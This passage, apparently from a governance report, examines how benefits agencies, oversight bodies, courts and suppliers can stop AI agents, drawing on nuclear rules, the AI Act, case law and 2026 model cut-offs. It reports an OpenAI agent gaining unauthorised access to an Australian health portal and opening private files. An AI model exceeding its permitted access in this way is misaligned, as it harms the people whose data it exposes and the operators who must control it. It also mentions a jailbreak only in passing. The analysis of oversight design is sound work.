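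Control Room also halts output if the control software fails. This suits research, where an unnecessary halt mostly delays an experiment. A benefits agency that copied it would send three-quarters of its claims into a queue every time the software failed. That may still be the right choice for the power to suspend payments, where a fault could do more harm than a stoppage. It is harder to defend for functions that only help staff find records, unless the agency suspects an attack.

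### The nuclear emergency rule

American nuclear regulation has a written rule that lets reactor staff act first in an emergency and notify afterwards. A reactor's licence conditions and technical specifications fix in detail what staff may do, and until the early 1980s the rules allowed no departure from them, even in an emergency. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a change in 1982, it explained that following a condition to the letter in an emergency could prevent staff from doing what was necessary to protect the public.

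The resulting rule is section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations, published in the eCFR, the government's online code. It lets the company that holds the licence take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under section 50.54(y), the company must first get approval from a licensed senior operator, at minimum.

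The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the company to tell the regulator, the NRC, as soon as practical after the departure and within an hour at most. While the event lasts, the company must also immediately report any worsening of conditions, whether its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. If the dedicated notification system is out of order, staff must use the ordinary telephone or any other method that will get the report through.

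The deadlines for routine shutdowns are longer. If the technical specifications require a shutdown, the company must report it within four hours of starting it. The same limit applies when the automatic protection system activates in a running reactor, unless the activation was part of a planned sequence. The NRC therefore requires faster notice when staff set a condition aside than when they follow the conditions and shut the plant down. A benefits agency could make the same distinction by requiring a short message for a halt that follows its authority table and a phone call for one that doesn't.

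Problems that aren't emergencies go through a slower route. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator can decide not to enforce a licence condition when following it would force an unnecessary shutdown with no benefit to safety. Plant staff can act on their own judgement when the public is in immediate danger, but they need the regulator's decision when the main concern is keeping the plant running.

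Government bodies need a similar exception because many have change-control rules that require approval before anyone alters a live system, and revoking an agent's credentials counts as an alteration. A cautious operator could conclude that a halt needs a form and two signatures, even if the authority table lets the operator order one. The agency should therefore state in its change-control rules that anyone with stop authority may order a halt within that authority without the usual approvals, but must alert the security officer at the same time.

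It would be risky to copy the nuclear rule's requirement that decisions pass to more senior staff when they are available. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. More senior staff who take over the decision need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement. At a benefits agency, such a rule could easily lead operators to look for an available manager before stopping the agent. It would be safer to let a manager take over the response once the agent has stopped.

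Senior reactor operators, like refinery operators, are also far better trained than the agency's staff. But the nuclear rule relies on their judgement in situations nobody planned for, while the agency's duty operator only has to use a control the agency has already prepared.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Notifying the security officer is an internal matter, but a serious fault may also trigger legal reporting deadlines. For high-risk systems in the EU, the main deadline is in the AI Act, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the Act sets maximum reporting periods.

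| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Latest time | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident under the AI Act | Provider, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| Death of a person | The same | 10 days | The same |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days | The same |
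| US reactor: emergency departure from licence conditions | Licence holder, to the NRC | 1 hour | The departure |
| US reactor: shutdown that the technical specifications require | Licence holder, to the NRC | 4 hours | The start of the shutdown |

Wrongful suspensions of benefits could fall in the first row, because the definition of a serious incident in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The agency's lawyers should advise on whether a morning of missed payments qualifies. They should also advise on when the reporting duty takes effect, because the Act's main requirements for high-risk benefits systems don't apply until December 2027.

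The provider has the duty to report, but the deadline can run from when the agency becomes aware of the fault. If the agency's staff spend ten days discussing it, the provider may have only five left to report. The law firm Freshfields, in its account of the Commission's consultation on serious incidents, explains that the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, here the agency, if the deployer can't reach the provider. Freshfields says this includes a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours. The agency's notice to the provider should therefore state when it was sent, and somebody should check the next morning for a reply.

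Article 73 also allows the initial report to be incomplete, so nobody has to finish the diagnosis before sending it. The provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Cutting the agent's access to the payment system probably leaves the evidence of what went wrong intact, but replacing the faulty version with an earlier one might not. Before the steward restores an earlier version, the agency should keep a complete copy of the faulty one and tell the supplier.

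If the cause was a cyberattack, separate reporting duties may apply under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the cybersecurity rules for the EU's own institutions, or the American rules on federal incident reporting. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would limit the AI Act report to violations of fundamental rights in sectors that already have an equivalent duty, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2. Everything else would go through the sector's own channel, so one attack could require two reports to two authorities. The security officer should keep a single page listing the current deadlines under each set of rules and the name of the person who sends each report.

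None of the deadlines in the table requires notice before a stop, and none helps with a fault that nobody has noticed. On 18 June 2026, according to Mediafax, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. A 15-day limit like the AI Act's would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, an agency has to review its agent's logs regularly, even when nobody has complained.

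### A model notice

Laws offer little guidance on what a notice should contain. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully explains how people should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft template for reporting incidents to a regulator. An agency could use it to check that its own notice records the facts it may need later.

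The invented agency's security officer might receive the notice below on the morning of the fault. Software fills in the first three rows and sends them as soon as the operator presses the control. The operator and the technicians add the rest over the next 15 minutes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What stopped | The agent's power to suspend payments, at 9:28. |
| Who ordered it | The duty operator, by name, acting alone under the authority table. |
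| What is still running | The agent still decides claims. Its proposed suspensions go to staff. |
| Why | Staff checked 40 recent decisions and found 10 wrongful suspensions. The normal rate is about one in a hundred. |
| What the halt did not undo | Earlier suspensions remain in force until staff check them. |
| What staff have preserved | Access logs since midnight, the agent's settings and a copy of the version in use, all stored where the agent cannot change them. |
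| What nobody understands yet | Whether last night's data update caused the fault, and whether anyone else has used the agent's credentials. |
| Request to the security officer | Check for signs of an intruder and say by 9:58 whether to cut all the agent's access. |
| Who else knows | The model steward, at 9:28. The administrator will hear by 10:28. |
| Review due | 10:28, with the operator, the steward and the security officer. The halt continues if the review is late. |

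The "why" row records what staff saw, without any theory about the cause, because an operator who writes "software fault" may persuade the security officer not to look for an intruder. The row for what nobody understands serves the same purpose as the nuclear rule on unexplained plant behaviour, and it should never be blank in a first notice.

The request gives the officer a deadline, but the halt does not depend on the answer. If the officer replies at 9:40 that there is no sign of an attack, the agent's power to suspend stays off, because finding no intruder doesn't explain why a quarter of its decisions are wrong. If the officer hasn't acknowledged the notice within ten minutes, the software should telephone the deputy on a line outside the agency's network.

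## How an oversight body can overrule the administrators

Under the rules so far, the invented agency's duty operator can stop the agent and alert the security officer at the same time. These rules don't help claimants if the administrator knows about the fault and orders staff to switch the agent back on. The administrator may fear a backlog or believe that the model steward will repair the fault by lunchtime. Somebody outside the agency then needs the power to keep the agent switched off.

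### Six powers in rising order

Oversight bodies have several powers short of ordering a halt. The table ranks their powers roughly by how much control each takes from the administrators. The speeds are estimates, and few bodies have all six powers.

| Power | Usual speed | Evidence needed | How administrators can resist or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Hours to weeks | A complaint or a reasonable question | Send partial records, or plead the supplier's trade secrets |
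| Recommend a change | Weeks to months | Findings that persuade | Accept the recommendation and change little |
| Impose conditions | Weeks to months | A breach of a rule, or a risk the body can describe | Follow the wording and defeat the purpose |
| Ask a court for an order | Hours to years | Enough to meet the court's test | Dispute the facts, then appeal |
| Order suspension directly | Hours to months | Whatever threshold the statute sets | Ask a court to suspend the order, or relaunch the system in a slightly different form |
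| Refuse to renew a time-limited permission | On the expiry date | Little, if the agency has to prove its case | Ask for an extension because the service can't cope without the system |

An oversight body needs little evidence to demand information, and it can hardly use its stronger powers without that information. The EU's AI Act requires providers to give authorities their technical documentation on a reasoned request. Article 74 adds access to training data and, as a last resort, source code. But an inspector would need only a list of the past hour's decisions and 40 files from it to detect the fault at the invented agency. The inspector should pick the files, because the agency could leave out embarrassing ones. Complaints from claimants may prompt the demand, but Perez notes that the AI Act only requires the authority to take a complaint into account.

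An agency can meet a condition without achieving its purpose. Perez describes how an American court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links, but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to deter users. The court held the company in contempt. A benefits agency ordered to have staff approve every suspension could likewise hire people to approve them without review. A better condition would require a result, such as a wrongful suspension rate of no more than 1% in a weekly sample that the oversight body draws itself.

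If a system runs on a time-limited permission, it stops unless somebody renews that permission. Delay then works against the administrators, who have to produce their evidence by a fixed date. Perez discusses this idea for AI processors and points out that it depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence. The annual waivers in the American memorandum M-25-21 work partly this way, but an official inside the agency renews them.

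Expiry dates can't deal with a fault that appears between renewals. They also stop being an effective check if the service can't run without the system. Without it, the invented agency's staff can process only a quarter of incoming claims, so its administrator could tell the oversight body that the service will collapse unless the permission is renewed. The body should therefore test the fallback before it first grants permission.

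### Asking a court or ordering a halt directly

Under American workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger may only inform the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. Unless the employer chooses to act, the danger continues until a judge intervenes.

Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator is also expected to go to court. But where a lawsuit isn't practicable, it may issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the regulator sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

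The main difference is whether the agent keeps running during the court case. At the invented agency, it would continue suspending payments while a court considered a petition, at a cost of about 1.04 million euros a day. If the oversight body could order a halt directly, the agent would stay off while a court considered the agency's challenge.

The harm from that second delay depends on how much the order halts. If it removes only the agent's power to suspend, the agent still decides claims and people keep their money, so a mistaken order does limited harm. A full halt does far more because the backlog keeps growing. With no extra staff, the total harm from the halt would exceed that from the fault during the nineteenth hour, and after sixty days nearly 1.3 million claims would be waiting. An oversight body should therefore have the power to order a short, narrow halt on its own, while a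 long shutdown of a whole service is better left to a judge.

The EU's directive on major industrial accidents, known as Seveso III, goes further than the Clean Air Act. According to Perez, it requires authorities to prohibit the use of a plant if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. This duty gives a regulator some protection from a minister who would prefer it to wait, though the minister's lawyers can still dispute whether a deficiency is serious.

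### What the AI Act lets public authorities order

The AI Act gives most of its enforcement powers to the national market surveillance authority. The table lists the powers relevant to a high-risk system. An "operator" here can be the provider or the deployer, so a government agency can be one.

| Article | What the authority has found | What it can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79(2) | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it | The authority sets one, of 15 working days at most |
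| 79(5) | The operator hasn't taken adequate action | Prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself | Begins when the operator's time runs out |
| 80 | The provider wrongly classed the system as not high-risk | Require the provider to meet the high-risk rules | The authority sets one |
| 82 | The system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Require the operator to take all appropriate measures | The authority sets one |
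| 83 | A formal fault persists, such as missing documentation | Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system | Without delay |

Article 81 covers disputes between member states over these measures. If a measure against a non-compliant system is found to be justified, every member state must restrict that system. Perez points out that a measure against a compliant but risky system does not automatically require other member states to act.

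Most of these terms come from product law and suit physical products better than a running agent. Perez connects them to running systems through the Act's definition of a recall, which includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. An authority could therefore require a benefits agency to turn off its agent.

If the invented agency's administrators took the full fifteen working days (three weeks) while the fault continued, the agent would wrongly suspend about 145,000 more people than usual. The authority may set a much shorter period. But under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, the operator normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. An authority that expects to act quickly should prepare its reasons for using that exception.

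The timetable also leaves a gap between Articles 82 and 83, which apply from August 2026 according to Perez, and the high-risk requirements, which don't bind benefits systems until December 2027. Until then, an authority would struggle to show that a benefits agent breaks those requirements. It could act sooner against a practice that Article 5 bans. Those prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

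### Nobody outside may press the stop button

Perez's main criticism of these powers is that no public authority may use the stop that Article 14 requires providers to build in. Articles 82 and 83 don't mention that stop, and an authority that wants a system stopped must tell an operator to act.

The gap is smaller in a government body than in a company because the overseer who controls the kill switch is already a public official. But the Act provides no quick way for someone independent of the agency to have the switch used.

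That person doesn't need a remote control. A regulator's login would give attackers one more account to steal, and the regulator may not know what else depends on the agent. Perez himself proposes that regulators should be able to order a party to use a control that the law obliges it to maintain. This seems better, provided the regulator can also check the result. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' pictures, the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. An inspector at the benefits agency could do better by looking for new suspensions in the payment system's records.

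### Who supervises the police and the EU's institutions

Article 74 requires each country to appoint its data protection authority, or a body with equivalent independence, to supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and the courts. These are some of the most sensitive uses, and ordinary product regulators do not supervise them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

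A benefits agency answers to the authority its country has chosen, unless its supplier's system design changes that. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models. The agency should find out which body supervises its agent before anything goes wrong.

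Article 5 has the Act's strictest form of outside control. Police may use live facial recognition and similar tools in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only where national law allows it. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

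This arrangement suits a tool that the police use occasionally for a particular search. A benefits agency couldn't ask for permission for each of 1,200 decisions an hour, but it could ask before giving its agent a new power, such as suspending payments.

### Korea's emergency request and Vietnam's incident power

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown when people face imminent physical harm, and the recipient may refuse only with good cause. Unlike Article 79 of the AI Act, Article 60 doesn't require the authority to find a breach or to give the operator time to correct it.

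However, the science minister may only recommend that developers and providers adopt emergency shutdown measures, so a recipient could have a duty to activate a shutdown that nobody has built, and might cite that as its good cause. Korea's newer AI law funds research into how to implement the shutdown. It also lets the minister order an operator to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

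Article 60 also provides weak independent oversight, because the people who may make the request run agencies themselves. The head of one ministry could ask another ministry to stop its system, but might hesitate if that ministry could do the same in return.

Under Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which has applied since March 2026, the competent state agencies may require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary" after a serious incident. Perez points out that they don't have to wait for the operator to fail first. They can use the power only after harm has begun, but the harm need not threaten anyone's life. If a wave of wrongful benefit decisions counts as a serious incident, Article 12 is therefore more useful than the Korean provision for stopping them.

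Article 35 also lets the authority halt an older system before any incident has occurred, whereas Article 12 requires one. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority may have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm.

### Ireland: an order against a system already in use

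Ireland's Department of Social Protection uses facial matching when people register for the Public Services Card, which they need for welfare payments. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection* describes an investigation that the regulator opened on its own initiative in July 2021. The regulator examined whether the department had a lawful basis for collecting and keeping the facial data and had told people enough about it.

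The regulator announced its decision on 12 June 2025, nearly four years later. It found that the department had identified no valid lawful basis for processing the data, fined it 550,000 euros, and ordered it to stop the processing within nine months unless it could identify one. The regulator said it wasn't challenging the policy behind the registration scheme and had found no evidence of poor security.

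The department went to court and argued that the regulator had found no harm to citizens and had only questioned how clear and precise the legal framework was, according to Biometric Update's *Use of digital ID to access essential services jumps in Ireland*. The nine months ended in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Ireland wants to make its welfare card more like a national ID* reported that the challenge was still pending that spring and that ministers were proposing to let people use the card as identification at banks. The government had issued about 3.2 million cards by then.

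The department had also resisted an earlier decision, in which the regulator found in 2019 that other public bodies had no legal basis for demanding the card. The department appealed against the enforcement notice, the two sides reached an agreement in 2021, and the regulator dropped enforcement. The card stayed in wide use during both disputes, the first of which lasted about two years, while the second had already run past the nine-month deadline.

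The case shows how hard it is to stop a system on which a large public service already depends. We can learn little from it about how quickly the regulator could stop a sudden fault, because the regulator was investigating a long-standing practice and allowed nine months for a remedy.

### Austria: an order before the system started

Austria's data protection authority acted before the public employment service made it compulsory for advisers to use AMAS, a system the service had been developing since 2016. Advisers were to use it from 1 January 2021. AMAS estimated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and career history, then placed the person in a high, medium or low group. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, people in the middle group would have received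 the most funding.

According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority investigated the processing on its own initiative and, on 16 August 2020, prohibited it with effect from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority reasoned that a public body needs a sufficiently precise statute before it profiles people. It also thought that advisers might in some cases rely on the score alone, which would break the EU's rules on automated decisions.

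A lower court annulled the prohibition on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The court held that existing law allowed the processing and that advisers would make the final decision. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely, but the court treated this as a separate question about how the service supervised its staff.

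The authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the annulment. The lower court reconsidered the case and again ruled for the employment service on 1 September 2025 (date from PPC Land). The ruling allowed the service to use the tool, but the service had already scrapped it. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reports that the deciding factor was advisers' power to override the score.

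An order against a system that nobody yet relies on can evidently have a lasting effect even if a court later rejects it. That makes early intervention attractive to an oversight body, but it also makes a mistake serious. Here, the service lost a tool that a court has since found lawful. Since advisers weren't yet using AMAS in earnest, nobody could measure how often they departed from its scores. A trial with a few hundred jobseekers could have answered that question better than five years of argument.

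Both authorities acted because they saw no proper legal basis. The hypothetical agency may have a sound legal basis for its agent and still suspend the wrong people. A data protection authority could then rely on other rules, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate, but neither case shows how quickly it could do so.

### Orders to the EU's own institutions

The EDPS has issued binding orders to two powerful bodies. In January 2022, after an inquiry that began in 2019, it ordered the police agency Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Europol had a year to deal with the data it already held. In June 2022, an amended Europol Regulation came into force with provisions that let the agency keep using much of that data. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul those provisions, and in 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible.

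The other order concerned the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, which the EDPS began investigating in 2021. In March 2024 the EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend certain transfers of data outside Europe by that December. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the order in court, but the Commission also changed its arrangements. In July 2025 the EDPS declared the breaches remedied and closed the case.

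Neither order concerned an AI component, but they show two alternatives to simple obedience. The institution can change the system enough to satisfy the overseer, or legislators can change the law. The Europol amendment disappointed the EDPS, but it was at least public.

### Courts: a quick stop, a late one and one that never came

In 2018 ViaQuatro, a private company that runs a line of the São Paulo metro, fitted platform doors with advertising screens and cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions. A consumer group sued, and within weeks a judge ordered the company to stop collecting the data. The court gave its full judgment against the company in 2021. The trains didn't need the cameras, so the judge could stop the data collection early without disrupting anyone's journey.

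Courts were much slower to affect Australia's robodebt scheme. The scheme calculated debts by averaging people's annual income, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied. In March 2017 a tribunal member held that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the ruling settled only that person's case, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. The national ombudsman investigated that year and recommended improvements. The department accepted them but kept using averages. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

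Officials did not abandon the method until November 2019, shortly before the court ruling mentioned earlier. An oversight body with power over the whole scheme could have acted on the tribunal's reasoning more than two years earlier. A statute could require an agency to tell its oversight body whenever a tribunal finds an automated method unlawful, even if the agency accepts the result in that case.

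Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but imposed conditions. It ruled in 2016 that judges could consider the scores when sentencing, provided that the scores didn't determine the sentence and that the report containing them carried a written warning about their limits. Adding the warning was simple, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed how any judge used the scores.

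### Blocking a restart and forbidding a stop

Some overrides apply when the system is already off. Suppose the agency has halted its AI agent and the administrator wants to restart it on Monday, but the oversight body doubts the repair. Blocking the restart would prevent further wrongful suspensions, but the backlog would grow and hurt people whose claims are waiting. The agency can reasonably be expected to show that the fault is gone, because its staff have the logs and the repaired version. In return, the oversight body should say what evidence would satisfy it.

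When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez emphasises that the return depended on proof that the airline had removed the risk, and did not have to wait for the accident investigation to end.

An oversight body could also forbid the agency to stop its agent, for example because stopping it would make claimants wait too long for a decision. In another setting, a US district court blocked the Department of the Interior's six-month suspension of deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010. The court did so because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed.

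The department withdrew that order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeal court reversed the finding because the injunction covered only the first order. An agency could evade an oversight body in the same way, by withdrawing a banned agent and launching a nearly identical one. The oversight body's order should therefore name the function that must stop and cover any replacement that performs it in much the same way.

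The oversight body at the invented agency should not be able to forbid a stop. If it did so wrongly, the duty operator could not prevent the agent from suspending payments to 300 people an hour without cause. The body can instead protect claimants by ordering the outcome it wants, such as continued payments to everyone who was receiving them the day before. Staff can then choose whether to achieve this with the agent, an earlier version of it or the fallback.

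### Are outside overrides worth the trouble?

Oversight bodies can be slow, as the Irish and Austrian cases show. An order that expires after a few days would help, because the body could issue it on preliminary evidence and any mistake would be short-lived. The body would still have to hear about the fault first. Perez proposes that when a deployer provides credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A government agency that wants to keep its system running is unlikely to provide such evidence, so its employees should be able to trigger the same duty. EU whistleblower protections already cover reports of breaches of the AI Act.

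Another objection is that overseers don't understand the technology. Perez accepts much of this, saying that regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate models and that both they and deployers depend on what the provider tells them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Similarly, an oversight body could place an inspector in a benefits agency with access to the steward's figures and the agent's logs. After a year of working beside the steward, the inspector might begin to see faults as the steward does, so the body should rotate its inspectors.

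The oversight body also needs less technical knowledge than the objection implies. Someone who knows the benefit rules can check 40 suspensions. Choosing which stop to order takes more knowledge of the system, though the agency's list of possible stops would help.

A harder objection is that ministers answer to voters for the benefits service, and a data protection authority doesn't. The Irish and Austrian orders both left room for elected politicians, because each prohibition rested on the lack of a proper legal basis, which a parliament could supply. Written reasons would let parliament and the public judge what the body had done. But an order against a dangerous fault shouldn't lapse because a minister objects, or it would fail in the situation that calls for an override. Time limits and court review seem a fair substitute for ministerial control for a few days or weeks.

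The risk of disruption affects the design more than any other objection. Perez cites research attributing the loss of roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs to the drilling suspension, and some of the rigs left permanently. An order that removed only the agent's power to suspend would do far less damage than a full halt. The agency must also be able to challenge the order quickly. A bill on AI companies before the US Congress would allow a request for reconsideration within 48 hours and require a decision within five days, while the order stayed in force.

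On balance, there is a strong argument for a narrow, temporary override but only a weak one for an open-ended override. There is little evidence on how either would work in a benefits agency, since most of the cases above concerned legal authority to use data and moved at the pace of ordinary litigation.

### A model override clause

An agency can't create a true override through its own rules, because the next administrator could repeal them. The clause below therefore belongs in a statute or in a directive from someone above the agency. The sixty-day limit comes from the Clean Air Act, and the other time limits are suggestions. In the clause, "Authority" means the oversight body.

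1. The Authority may require the Agency to hand over any records it names within four hours, including files that the Authority picks at random. It may treat an unexplained refusal as evidence for an order under paragraph 2.
2. The Authority may order the Agency to stop an AI component, or one of its functions, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the component is causing serious harm or is about to, and that the Agency hasn't prevented it. The Authority need not know the cause.
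3. The order must name the function and use the narrowest halt likely to end the harm. It also covers any replacement that performs the function in substantially the same way. It may disable the fallback only if no other halt would work.
4. The Authority gives the order to the Administrator, or to the Duty Director at night, through a channel that lets the recipient verify the sender. If the Agency doesn't confirm the halt within 15 minutes, the Authority may give the order to the duty operator, who must carry it out. The Agency may not discipline anyone for obeying.
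5. Within one hour of the halt, the Agency must show the Authority, from records that the component cannot alter, that the function has stopped.
6. Within 24 hours, the Authority must give written reasons. They must state the evidence for the order, the proof that would justify a restart and who may certify it.
7. The order lasts seven days. The Authority may renew it on fresh evidence for up to 14 days at a time. Only a court may extend it beyond sixty days in total.
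8. The Agency may ask the Authority to reconsider at any time, and the Authority must answer within 48 hours. The Agency may then apply to the court, which must hear the case within five days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.
9. The Authority may forbid a restart until it receives the proof named under paragraph 6, within the time limits in paragraph 7. When an order expires, the component stays off until the person with restart authority decides otherwise.
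10. The Authority may not forbid the Agency to stop an AI component. It may order the Agency to keep paying claimants, or to maintain another minimum service, by any safe means the Agency chooses.

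## When the supplier or another government pulls the switch

Under the model override clause, an oversight body that stops the invented agency's agent must give written reasons within 24 hours, but the company that hosts the agent's model might not have to give the agency any. If the company's servers stop responding, the agent stops deciding claims, regardless of who in the agency has the authority to stop it.

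An institution that rents a model can stop only its own use of it. The benefits agency can pause its agent, cancel its credentials or end the contract. The supplier can cut off one customer or withdraw the model from everyone at once. It might withdraw the model because it is dangerous, because it is an old version due for retirement, or because a government, possibly a foreign one, has ordered it to.

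Withdrawing a model doesn't stop the agency's program, which keeps running and waiting for the model's answers. If the program freezes a payment while the model checks a claim, a cut-off during the check would leave the claimant without money even though nobody has decided the claim. The agency should have the program release the freeze and pass the claim to staff if no answer arrives within about a minute.

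### Where the model runs

The supplier's power depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. The agency could send requests to the supplier's machines, as it does now. It could have the supplier install a copy in an environment that the government or its contractor controls. Or it could use a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

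| Where the model runs | What the supplier can do to the copy in use | What else could cut the institution off | What the institution takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's machines | Slow it, change it, replace it or withdraw it | An order to the supplier from any government with power over it | The software that connects to the model |
| Government-controlled environment | Nothing directly, if it has no access; it can still decide what goes into the next version | An order from the institution's own government, the end of the licence, or a failure at the cloud operator | Testing each version and controlling access |
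| The institution's machines, with downloaded weights | Nothing | An order from the institution's own government, or a failure of its own machines | Hosting, security, repairs and every technical means of stopping the model |

*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a column from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, argues for open platforms because companies and governments have shown that they can restrict access to the leading models. A supplier can't recall a downloaded copy of a model, but an agency that runs its own copy also can't rely on the supplier to halt it. The agency also has to employ people who can keep the machines running and secure. That may be too much for a small agency, though several agencies could share one installation.

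### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. It was the first model of its class that ordinary customers could use. A related model, Mythos 5, was open only to selected partners. Both were unavailable by the end of the week.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the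 directive.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to eWeek, it couldn't separate users by nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 was still off two weeks later.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, and it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173* gives the administration's side. Officials had learned of the jailbreak from Amazon and telephoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They complained that he hadn't taken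 the matter seriously enough, because instead of shutting the model down he explained why he saw no need to.

How the directive arrived matters more to a public body than the reason for it. It came at 11:21 p.m. Brussels time on a Friday, so a European agency using Fable 5 would have had only its night staff to deal with the loss, and the supplier could not have offered it an exception.

The cut-off was also much broader than the order behind it. The supplier had no narrower switch ready, so everybody lost access, including any American agency whose staff were all citizens. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An American agency that could prove who uses its system might be easier to reconnect. This wouldn't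 help the invented agency, because nearly all the staff of a European benefits office are foreign nationals under American law.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Any agency that had moved a live service to it would have had to move back, which is easy only if somebody has kept the previous model's settings and test results. An agency could reasonably wait some weeks before depending on a new model, and keep the previous one ready for some months after that.

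### When the institution's own government gives the order

American agencies had already lost access to Anthropic's models once, in February, on the order of their own president. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump announced on social media at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it more heavily, such as the Department of Defense, had six months to phase it out.

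Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude the following Tuesday. Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude, and on Monday 2 March it was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

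That instruction came one working day after the order. An agency needs its list of dependencies before anyone cuts off its access to the model, because the people who know which tasks rely on the model may not be at work when it stops.

On 26 March, less than a month after the President issued the directive, the court temporarily blocked it. An agency that had only cut off access could have reconnected within minutes, while one that had deleted its settings and reassigned its staff would have had to rebuild the service. When an order's legality is disputed, an agency should comply in the way that is easiest to undo, if the order allows it.

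The directive covered use of the technology, wherever the model was hosted, so an agency with a copy on government machines also had to stop using it.

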